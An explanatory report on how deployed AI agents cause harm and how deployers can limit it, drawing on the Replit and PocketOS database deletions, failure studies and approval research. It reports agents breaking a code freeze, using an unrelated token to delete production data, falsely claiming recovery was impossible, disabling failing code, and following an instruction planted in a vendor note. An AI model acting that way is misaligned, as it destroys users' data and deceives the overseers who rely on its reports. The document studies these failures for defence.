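Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the Munich Regional Court held Google liable on 9 June 2026 for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The case concerned harm to the publishers' reputations rather than a promise to a customer, so it supports Moffatt's general principle more than its specific result.

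Publicity can be enough to make a company keep a chatbot's promise. In 2026 a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for a used car, which was the amount the customer still owed on it. According to The Drive, the sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the price the dealership would pay. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after CBC News got in touch.

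A price offer is fairly easy to control with code. The dealership could have the model request offers from a function that calculates the price from the car's valuation, and display only that figure as an offer. General statements about policy are harder to control because customers can ask about them in so many ways. The company can show its approved policy text next to the model's explanation, or have a second model compare the two before the customer sees the answer. The second model will miss some errors, and Moffatt suggests that showing the correct text may not excuse a wrong explanation. But both measures should reduce the number of customers who rely on a rule that doesn't exist.

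### Which rules can move into code

Fixed rules handle exceptions badly. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer spent those 30 days in hospital. Most shops would want to make an exception, but code that checks only the date will reject the return. Sierra found that the strongest models searched the bank's documents again when a customer mentioned a medical emergency partway through a conversation, since a different procedure might then apply. Writing code in advance for every such case would be slow, and the shop would still miss some.

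Air Canada's case also shows how rigidity can prolong a dispute. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline offered only a $200 coupon and then defended a legal claim worth less than $900. Someone with the discretion to pay the difference could have settled the matter early.

But a dishonest customer can also claim to have been in hospital, and the model can't check. A sensible compromise is to let the model decide whether an exception seems justified and have the code limit the cost. The shop could let the model waive the 30-day deadline on orders up to $60, once a year per customer, and send all other requests for exceptions to staff. The model will sometimes waive the deadline for dishonest customers, but each can gain at most $60 a year.

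Most rules divide in a similar way:

| Rule | What code can enforce | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the customer paid | The whole rule, using the order record | Nothing |
| Accept returns for 30 days | The date, and a limit on exceptions | Whether illness or a death justifies an exception |
| Refund damaged goods | The amount, and one refund per item | Whether the photo shows damage |
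| Get the customer's confirmation first | A button that shows the exact action | Whether the customer has understood the options |
| Offer a reasonable price for a used car | A maximum based on the valuation | What to offer below the maximum |
| Explain the refund policy correctly | Display of the approved text | How the policy applies to this customer |

The confirmation button would fix the problem that Yao and colleagues' database check misses. The refund function wouldn't run until the customer pressed the button, so the model would no longer have to decide whether a vague "sounds good" counts as consent.

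Moving a rule into code also creates a maintenance problem. A manager can change a sentence in the prompt in a minute, but a change to the payment system may have to wait for a developer. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days over Christmas and updates only the prompt, the assistant will tell customers they have 60 days, and the code will reject their returns after 30. The shop will have made the kind of false promise that cost Air Canada money, even though the hard check worked as written. To avoid this, the shop can store the number of days in one place and use that value in both the prompt and the payment code.

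## Harmful actions with no attacker involved

A no-attacker failure is a harmful action that a model feature takes without anyone trying to cause it. For example, the shop's assistant can still cancel the wrong one of Ana's orders even if the shop correctly identifies her, limits the assistant's tokens to her records, prevents couriers' notes from triggering payments, and enforces the refund rules in code.

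### How an ordinary request goes wrong

A model can act on outdated or guessed information. At 10:00 Ana asks whether her lamp has shipped, and the assistant checks the order and tells her it hasn't. At 10:40 she asks to cancel. If the model relies on the status it read at 10:00, it may cancel the order and refund her even though the lamp has since shipped.

When a language model can't find the target of a request, it can act on a plausible substitute. For example, if a customer mistypes an order number and the lookup finds nothing, the model might cancel their most recent order instead of asking which one they meant.

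In a long session, the model can lose a constraint. For example, Ana says early on to cancel nothing until she has spoken to her sister. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software shortens long conversations, often by replacing the older part with a summary. This is known as compaction. If the summary leaves out Ana's condition, the model no longer has it. Models also sometimes fail to follow instructions that are still in the prompt.

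A model can take a destructive shortcut to get around an obstacle. Suppose a customer, Ana, wants to change her delivery address, but the shop's system doesn't allow address changes while an order is open. The model cancels her order to clear the error, then changes the address.

All of these calls pass the shop's checks, because Ana is allowed to cancel her own orders. The code can't check whether the model guessed an order number or got it from the database, because the tool call looks the same either way.

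Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked for such mistakes by reading the complete records of 900 agent runs. Three models each attempted ten tasks 30 times, with file names and data changing between attempts. The tasks were ordinary office computing, such as creating folders, extracting lines from a long text file, and answering questions from spreadsheets and databases. Roig found four recurring patterns:

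- **Acting without checking.** Models guessed how a database was organised instead of inspecting it.
- **Substituting for something missing.** When the item in the request didn't exist, models used a similar one.
- **Distraction by irrelevant data.** Some tasks included tables or files that the answer didn't need, and models used them anyway.
- **Breaking down under load.** On longer tasks, models wrote malformed tool calls, repeated themselves or recovered badly from errors.

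These were sandbox tasks, so the mistakes produced wrong answers and harmed nobody. The models also had little opportunity to forget an instruction over hours of work or to destroy anything valuable. The clearest examples of those failures come from real products.

### The Replit database deletion

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, runs commands and manages the app's database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent about nine days using Replit to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded.

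Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, meaning it should change nothing. According to SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. SaaStr had assumed that the test version of the app had its own database, but the test and live versions shared one, so the commands deleted live records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

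The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported on 19 July that a rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had probably guessed. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

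Lemkin kept using the service and tried again to freeze the code. On 20 July, the agent broke the freeze seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce one.

Lemkin said he had given the agent an instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the sources differ on what the instruction prohibited. SaaStr connects it to the code freeze. The Register reports his remark alongside a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. In both accounts, the agent had the access to carry out the action, and repeating the instruction did not prevent it.

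Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as Dhaka Stream reported. Within days Replit announced several changes:

- Apps would get separate development and production databases, and the agent would work on the development one by default. This was still in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.
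- A one-click restore would cover the code, the database and the agent's conversation.
- The agent would be able to read Replit's documentation, so that it could tell users about rollbacks.
- A planning-only mode would let users discuss changes without the agent making any.

Separating the databases is the most important change because it would have protected the live records whatever the agent did. Better documentation makes a false answer about backups less likely, but the agent can still give one. SaaStr noted that none of the changes seemed to enforce a code freeze during normal work.

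### The PocketOS deletion

A similar deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 affected many more people. The company sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the hosting company, Railway, published its own account.

On 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

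The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived at counters where the staff had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The lasting loss was small, but the disruption harmed firms and travellers who had never used the agent.

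The companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that the backups were lost with the volume. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's setup process made the broadest kind easiest to choose, and that the backups only appeared to be lost. Railway's account is more reliable on the backups because Crane wrote before the recovery. But a narrower token might not have helped, because the scopes Abdelwahab describes mostly limit which projects a token can reach. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume.

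Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them through its website, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, were immediate. A Railway employee explained this difference to a customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum. That customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

Both agents wrote apologies that the press quoted widely. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, put the Replit agent's "catastrophic failure on my part" in the headline. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This statement is weak evidence of the cause, though Crane treats it as a confession. A model produces such an explanation after the event, from a conversation in which an angry user has just described what went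 wrong. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback, which gives little reason to trust its account of its own behaviour. The guess about staging is plausible because it fits the PocketOS agent's actions, but confirming it would require a log of what the agent read and did.

### A study of 547 reported failures

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied failures of coding assistants during ordinary use. They collected 16,586 public GitHub issue reports about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models filtered these down to 789 candidates. Three people then read the candidates and removed setup mistakes, feature requests and bugs without real consequences, leaving 547 incidents.

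The paper sorts the incidents, together with failures described in 185 earlier papers, into 33 types under seven headings: security and privacy, damage to systems, code correctness, truthful reporting by the agent, maintainability, instruction following, and legal or ethical problems. An incident could belong to several types. The most common was breaking an explicit constraint, which happened in 221 incidents. The agent carried out destructive operations in 134 incidents and got around an access restriction in 100. In 86, it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had.

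They also assigned contributing factors, again allowing more than one for each incident:

| Contributing factor | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | 244 (44.6%) | Told to keep an existing design, an agent rewrote it |
| Blindness to what is security-critical | 141 (25.8%) | An agent took secrets from a local file to get past an access error |
| Hallucination about the system | 136 (24.9%) | An agent proposed rebuilding a login system that already worked |
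| Wrong setup of tools or connections | 134 (24.5%) | An agent added a library that crashed the production platform |
| Reward exploitation | 122 (22.3%) | An agent disabled code that caused errors instead of fixing it |
| Failure to retrieve current information | 105 (19.2%) | An agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the live one |
| Overactive safety training | 15 (2.7%) | An agent deleted the list of offensive words that a moderation filter needed |

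Instruction prioritisation failure means the agent pursued its main task at the expense of a constraint the user had stated. At 44.6%, it is the largest factor by a wide margin, but it partly restates the most common type of incident, because anyone reading that an agent broke an explicit rule will naturally conclude that it gave the rule too little weight. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the model's attention favours the rewriting task over prohibitions, but this can't be tested from the reports because they rarely include a full record of what the agent did. In a closer look at 15 incidents, the researchers attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. The 44.6% is therefore evidence that users often report agents overriding their instructions, but weaker evidence of why the agents did so.

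The 547 incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the same tools completed without trouble. People are also more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy comment, which probably inflates the share of incidents the researchers rated high or critical (326 of the 547). Bug fixing and system setup account for more than 65% of the incidents, but they may also be what people use these tools for most.

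Comparing severity between tasks is more informative because a task's popularity doesn't directly affect it, though people may still report minor failures more readily for some tasks than others. Damage was high or critical in 65.1% of bug-fixing incidents and 68.4% of setup incidents. The share was under half for documentation and optimisation, which usually require fewer changes to a running system. This pattern supports limiting an agent's write access to the tasks that need it.

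Some of the damage went unnoticed for a long time. In one incident, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small, 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large businesses and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

### From coding tools to support desks and banks

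A coding agent can usually run almost any command that its login permits, including commands nobody anticipated. The PocketOS agent could search files for a token, which a shop assistant with five functions cannot do. Destructive shortcuts are therefore probably rarer in support features than in coding tools, and any that occur must use functions the deployer connected. For example, an assistant can cancel an order to unlock an address only if it has access to a function that cancels orders.

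Even without such freedom, any feature that looks up records and enters names, dates or account numbers can make guesses and substitutions. Roig's spreadsheet and database tasks resemble this work, and similar errors caused many of the failures in *τ-bench*'s simulated shop.

A feature is more likely to drop a constraint when it has to handle more text. A five-minute chat about a parcel rarely needs compaction, but an office assistant may have to read thousands of emails. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent started deleting emails. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

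The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the case as Yue's report and does not confirm the cause. Compaction could explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue repeatedly told it to stop. The software may not have passed those messages to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and continued. In either case, typing "stop" into the chat did not reliably stop the agent.

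In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking the support assistant built into Railway's platform to analyse a connection error. They say it deleted the database and the disk holding its data, and set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab says that this assistant holds destructive changes for the user to review, so the customer may have approved the change without understanding it. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but it describes much the same shortcut.

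Mistakes by language model features in deployed services often harm people who did not choose the model, write its instructions or see its tool calls. A developer using a coding agent can usually see what it changed and restore an earlier version of the code. But if a bank's assistant sends a payment to the wrong one of two people called J. Martin, the customer may have to rely on the recipient to return it. If a clinic's office agent cancels the wrong appointment, the patient may not find out until they arrive. Some of these mistakes may stay hidden for a long time.

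Mistakes by support features are also less likely to appear in studies like Al Hasan and Biswas's. Developers know which tool they were using and have a public place to report its mistakes. A customer whose order disappears may blame the shop's staff or assume they pressed the wrong button. A lack of reports about support features is therefore only weak evidence that they make fewer mistakes.

### Whether better models remove the problem

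Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access in realistic browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

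That is a substantial improvement, but Sol was a poor starting point. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that destructive actions have become less common, but notes that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's models on this measure. It also objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks. This objection matters less for a shop choosing a support assistant than for a general judgement of the model, because everyday tasks are what the shop needs the assistant to do.

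Anthropic reports in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. If that is right, warning a model again in the prompt that an action is forbidden, as Lemkin did repeatedly, may not help much, because the model already has that information.

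Some of these failures may decline faster than others. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, reports of agents forgetting earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. The researchers suggest that models able to read more text at once may be responsible, but they could not confirm this because most reports don't consistently give the model version. Roig's results suggest that size alone may not help much. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did only slightly better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 did much better, and Roig credits its additional training because an earlier version with the same architecture had scored lower. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models now.

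More capable models could also do more damage when they take destructive shortcuts. After an access error, the PocketOS agent found another credential and completed the deletion. An agent that couldn't find one would have had to stop. A more capable model might recognise that it should ask first, but if it doesn't, it will have more ways around the obstacle.

Deployers also respond to better models by giving them more work. If the rate of harmful actions per task halves and the number of tasks triples, harmful actions rise by 50%. A company might reasonably accept this for three times the useful work, but it would still need a way to limit the damage from each mistake.

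### Controls outside the model

Keeping test and production systems separate protects live data while an agent builds or repairs software. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to the development database, and, according to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. A mistaken delete command can then remove test records but not customers' records.

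The separation between test and production systems has to cover credentials as well as databases. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent could reach a token that worked in production. Companies should keep production tokens off any machine where an agent works on test systems and give the agent a login that the production system rejects.

A support assistant can't work only on test data, because Ana needs a real refund. The shop can still test new versions of the assistant on a separate system before customers use them. For the live assistant, delays and checks on a record's current state are more useful.

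Delaying a deletion gives people time to cancel it before the data is lost. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, delay is the default. The program calculates when the deletion is due, marks the volume, and leaves the data in place until then. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough.

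The delay has to apply to every route, as Meta's address check did. Railway had left it out of the interface that customers' agents were most likely to use. Putting the delay in the deletion function itself avoids that gap.

A shop can delay some other actions too, such as by keeping a cancelled order's stock reserved for an hour or sending refunds to the payment processor at the end of the day. The right delay depends on how much harm waiting could do. A customer with a stolen card needs the bank to freeze it immediately, and a mistaken freeze is usually easier to reverse than a thief's purchases. Delays also help only if someone notices the mistake before the action takes effect. No reasonable delay would have been long enough for a mistake like the cloud database that the developer discovered after six months.

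To check the live state, the code reads the record again just before it acts. In the lamp example, the cancellation function would look up the order at 10:40, find that the lamp had shipped, and reject the call. A more general method uses a version number that changes whenever anyone edits the record. The code saves the number when the model reads the order and compares it with the current one before making a change. If they differ, the model has to read the order again.

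The same function should require an exact order number and return an error if no such order exists, instead of choosing the closest match. Before a deletion, the code can check whether the target belongs to production or whether a running service is using it. Crane complained that Railway's interface made neither check. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend checking the live system before an agent proposes any high-impact change.

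Deployers can also turn constraints into settings that code enforces. A code freeze could remove the agent's permission to write files and run database changes until a person restores it. An email assistant in "suggest only" mode could have no access to the delete function, so it could not delete email even if the instruction were lost during compaction. A stop button could cancel the agent's credentials instead of adding another message to the conversation. These settings cover only the constraints a deployer has anticipated, and Ana's request to wait until she has spoken to her sister is unlikely to be one of them.

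Live checks also can't determine what the customer meant. If Ana has two identical lamps on order for different addresses and the model cancels the wrong one, the cancellation passes the checks because the order number is valid, the record is current and neither lamp has shipped.

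## Approval, detection and recovery

The shop could keep the assistant from cancelling the wrong lamp by asking Ana to confirm first. The confirmation prompt has to show the delivery address, because she knows the lamps by where they are going and an order number alone wouldn't help her much. If she approves the wrong cancellation anyway, someone has to notice the mistake and reverse it before the unwanted lamp ships.

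### What a reviewer sees

An approval prompt usually describes only the next action, but the problem may lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The user trusts the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so the prompt gives them no reason to refuse.

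The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
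| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but reviewers needed at least twice as long with either of the last two prompts as with the short description. The last prompt did better than the full log, though the results are also compatible with no difference. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

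An approval prompt can also show a command without showing its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who approves a routine build command, unaware that a malicious component will read a private login key during the build. Researchers have also deceived reviewers about what they were approving. A deployer should therefore have ordinary code write the prompt from the tool call and the live record, instead of letting the model describe its own action.

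### How repeated requests wear reviewers down

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to object when they have something substantial to read.

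Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic screener, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the screener missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. This is good evidence for screening obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence for screening refunds, where a bad request can look exactly like a good one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

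Reviewers also seem to become more lenient over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

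Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They warn that when a tool turns repeated approvals into a standing permission, those approvals may reflect fatigue. Asking people to write rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some approved each action, some left the decisions mostly to a model, and some set rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either other method. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

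### Defects that careful reviewers miss

Reviewers can also miss a problem while looking for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people wear eye-tracking glasses while they worked with a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

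They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they had done more than run the required check, but many of their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

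Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Eye movements were less informative and did not reliably distinguish people who found a defect from those who missed it. A recent failure may also have made people more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this comparison needs repeating.

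The 39% rate can't be applied to staff who review refunds, because it varied from 8% to 75% between tasks within the study. But the participants' confidence is a problem for any deployer that relies on reviewers to know when they are unsure.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. During review, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. Some trusted the agent most when it worked in areas they knew little about, such as with a software library they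 had never used.

These shortcuts are often sensible for a prototype but riskier for actions with lasting effects on someone else, and adding more approval buttons doesn't remove them. A deployer can require approval for only a few consequential actions and give the reviewer specific information to compare. An employee reviewing a $440 refund should see the price paid, earlier refunds on the order and the customer's photograph. The shop can also add known bad requests to the queue, without paying them, to measure how many its staff catch.

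### Why a harmful call looks normal

Suppose a shop's log records that the support assistant refunded Ana $60 for a vase at 14:02. The entry is the same whether the vase was broken, Ana lied, the model misread her question or the model followed an instruction in a courier's note. The credential was valid, the assistant had permission to use the function, and the payment succeeded, so an alarm that looks for failed logins or refused requests would not go off.

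Meta had this difficulty even after it knew about the flaw in its Instagram recovery tool, so its count of victims was only an upper bound.

To tell such cases apart, an investigator needs to know what led to the call. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what an incident report on an agent should contain. The list includes the identity behind each tool call, the functions the agent actually used, and all the text available to the model at the time, stored so that nobody can alter it. With these records, the shop could discover that 40 unusual refunds had all followed the same sentence in a courier's note.

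Such a log also holds customers' private messages, so it needs its own access limits and a deletion date. The EU's AI Act says the logs it requires must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attacker plants material gradually and nobody notices the compromise until later.

Detecting a pattern across many calls is often easier than judging a single call. The shop can watch for a jump in refunds for one product, or for nearly identical wording from many customers. Some events should never occur. Meta's rules prohibited sending reset links to unfamiliar addresses, so a program that checked each link's destination against the addresses on file could have raised an alarm at the first violation, provided it did not depend on the faulty code.

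### Errors that turn into plausible text

A model feature can also hide a failure by writing something believable about it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results through messaging apps. Each failure went unnoticed for a time while the automatic checks reported no problem.

In four of the 22 incidents, errors turned into plausible text. In one, a text-encoding fault filled a store of notes with error messages. A model assigned to find themes in those notes then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. The other 18 incidents had more ordinary causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled or an error message that lost its details as it passed between programs.

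The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. A backup that kept failing went unnoticed the longest because the diagnostic tools lacked permission to examine the disk and returned empty results, which looked normal. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Problems that the tests caught early would not have entered the study, so this figure doesn't show that the tests were useless. Wu, who ran the system, also classified the incidents with help from an AI model, so the percentages describe a single assistant that was watched unusually closely.

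The same thing could happen with a refund. If the payment call fails and the model tells Ana that her money is on its way, she may wait a week before complaining. The shop can prevent this by having code send the confirmation only after the payment processor reports success. It can also compare the assistant's promises with the processor's records each night. The shop should send any alarm through a system that doesn't depend on the assistant. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours setting had silenced even the emergency channel.

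### The cost of late discovery

If abuse continues at a steady rate, the total loss is roughly

loss = abuses per day × average loss per abuse × days until the deployer stops it.

The last term includes the time to discover the abuse and the time to end it. In Wu's incidents, discovery took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. Meta's case was similar. It disabled the recovery tool on the day it found the problem, 44 days after the breach began, according to the dates in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The breach affected at most 20,225 accounts, or about 460 a day. At that pace, discovery within a week would have limited the damage to about 3,200 accounts.

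Finding the problem a week earlier would have spared 16% of the victims if the abuse had continued at a steady rate, and about half if it had doubled every week. The abuse probably accelerated, because instructions were spreading on Telegram.

A deployer can reduce the loss per refund, the number of fraudulent refunds per day, or the number of days before the fraud is noticed. A $60 cap on each refund limits the first, and a daily cap on total refunds limits the combined effect of the first two. If a shop allows $2,000 of automatic refunds a day and takes five days to notice a fraud, it can lose at most $10,000. Without a daily cap, the shop can't know in advance how much it could lose in those five days.

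Alarms also create work for staff. If 100 of the shop's 20,000 monthly refund requests lead to wrong payments, and an alarm catches 60 of them but also flags 1% of the other requests, staff have to sort 60 real cases from 199 false ones. The shop can manage that, but a company with a hundred times as many requests would get about 26,000 alerts a month, and its staff might start dismissing them as quickly as developers approve prompts.

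### Switching off a function and undoing its effects

Meta had to disable its whole recovery tool. A shop can prepare a separate switch for each sensitive function, so that it can stop refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions about parcels and passes refund requests to staff. The refund switch belongs in the code that pays refunds, where it covers chat, email and scheduled jobs. It should also hold payments that are still waiting and cancel any unused tokens. Someone on duty needs the authority to use it at any time, since an hour without automatic refunds does the shop little harm.

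Stopping the function does not undo earlier damage. To repair the affected records, the deployer needs a list of them and their previous contents, which are available only if the code saved both before each change.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which an agent detects an incident, contains it, restores the earlier state and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The paper reports success rates above 90% for the repairs. But in the tests of a coding agent, that rate leaves out 18 of the 25 kinds of incident, which were treated as impossible to remedy. These included reading sensitive files, deleting them and posting them online. When a model wrote the recovery rules, it sometimes included steps that the agent had no means of carrying out, such as "restore deleted file", which requires the deployer to have made a backup.

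Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover their data in 40% of cases, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29%. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly reversed, so both shares are likely higher than in ordinary use. The Replit deletion shows that a user can have a working rollback without knowing it.

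Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup and interrupted the user less. A shop could hold large batches of record changes the same way and show staff the resulting differences, which are easier to judge than a list of commands. This protects data from unwanted changes, but it can't take back information that has already left the system.

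### Reaching a person and notifying victims

When the assistant is the main support channel, switching it off also takes away victims' main way to ask for help. Even before Meta had the assistant, people with hijacked accounts were asking their state attorneys general for help, according to *Attorney General Hilgers Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, from the Nebraska Attorney General's Office.

A deployer needs staff who can help owners recover their accounts without the assistant. The staff must be able to freeze an account immediately, but return it only after checking the owner's identity, because a thief can also call and claim to be the victim. The deployer also needs enough staff to handle a large incident. If each of 20,225 owners needed 20 minutes with a person, the calls would occupy nearly 170 full-time employees for a week. Meta reduced this work by sending potentially affected accounts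 through an automatic security check, but owners who had lost access to their old email address might still have needed help from a person.

Meta notified Nebraska on 5 June, five days after discovering the problem. ClaimDepot lists reports to California, Maine and Vermont on the same day. Its article, last updated on 11 June, gave 19 June as the planned date for notifying users. An account owner who hears early can warn friends about messages from the thief, or check other accounts that share the same email address. A deployer can send a short warning first and the details later. Meta did not know what the intruders had read, so it was safest for owners to assume they had read everything.

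Rules for reporting AI incidents cover only some cases. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act's main requirements for such systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Pustozerova and colleagues note that harm triggers the reporting duty, so providers don't have to report a compromise that hasn't caused the kinds of harm the Act lists. This spares companies from reporting every weakness, but regulators may not hear about a flaw until it has caused harm. A shop's refund assistant may not count as high-risk, in which case data breach laws are more likely to apply.

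### Which functions to grant

A deployer should work out how it would reverse each action before connecting the function. The answers differ a good deal:

| Function | What the deployer can restore | What it can't restore | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address before dispatch | The old address, if the code saved it | Very little | Automatic, with a notice to the customer |
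| Issue a refund | Money still waiting to go out | Money already paid, unless the customer returns it | Automatic up to a cap |
| Delete a record | The record, during a delay or from a working backup | Anything newer than the backup | Mark for deletion only |
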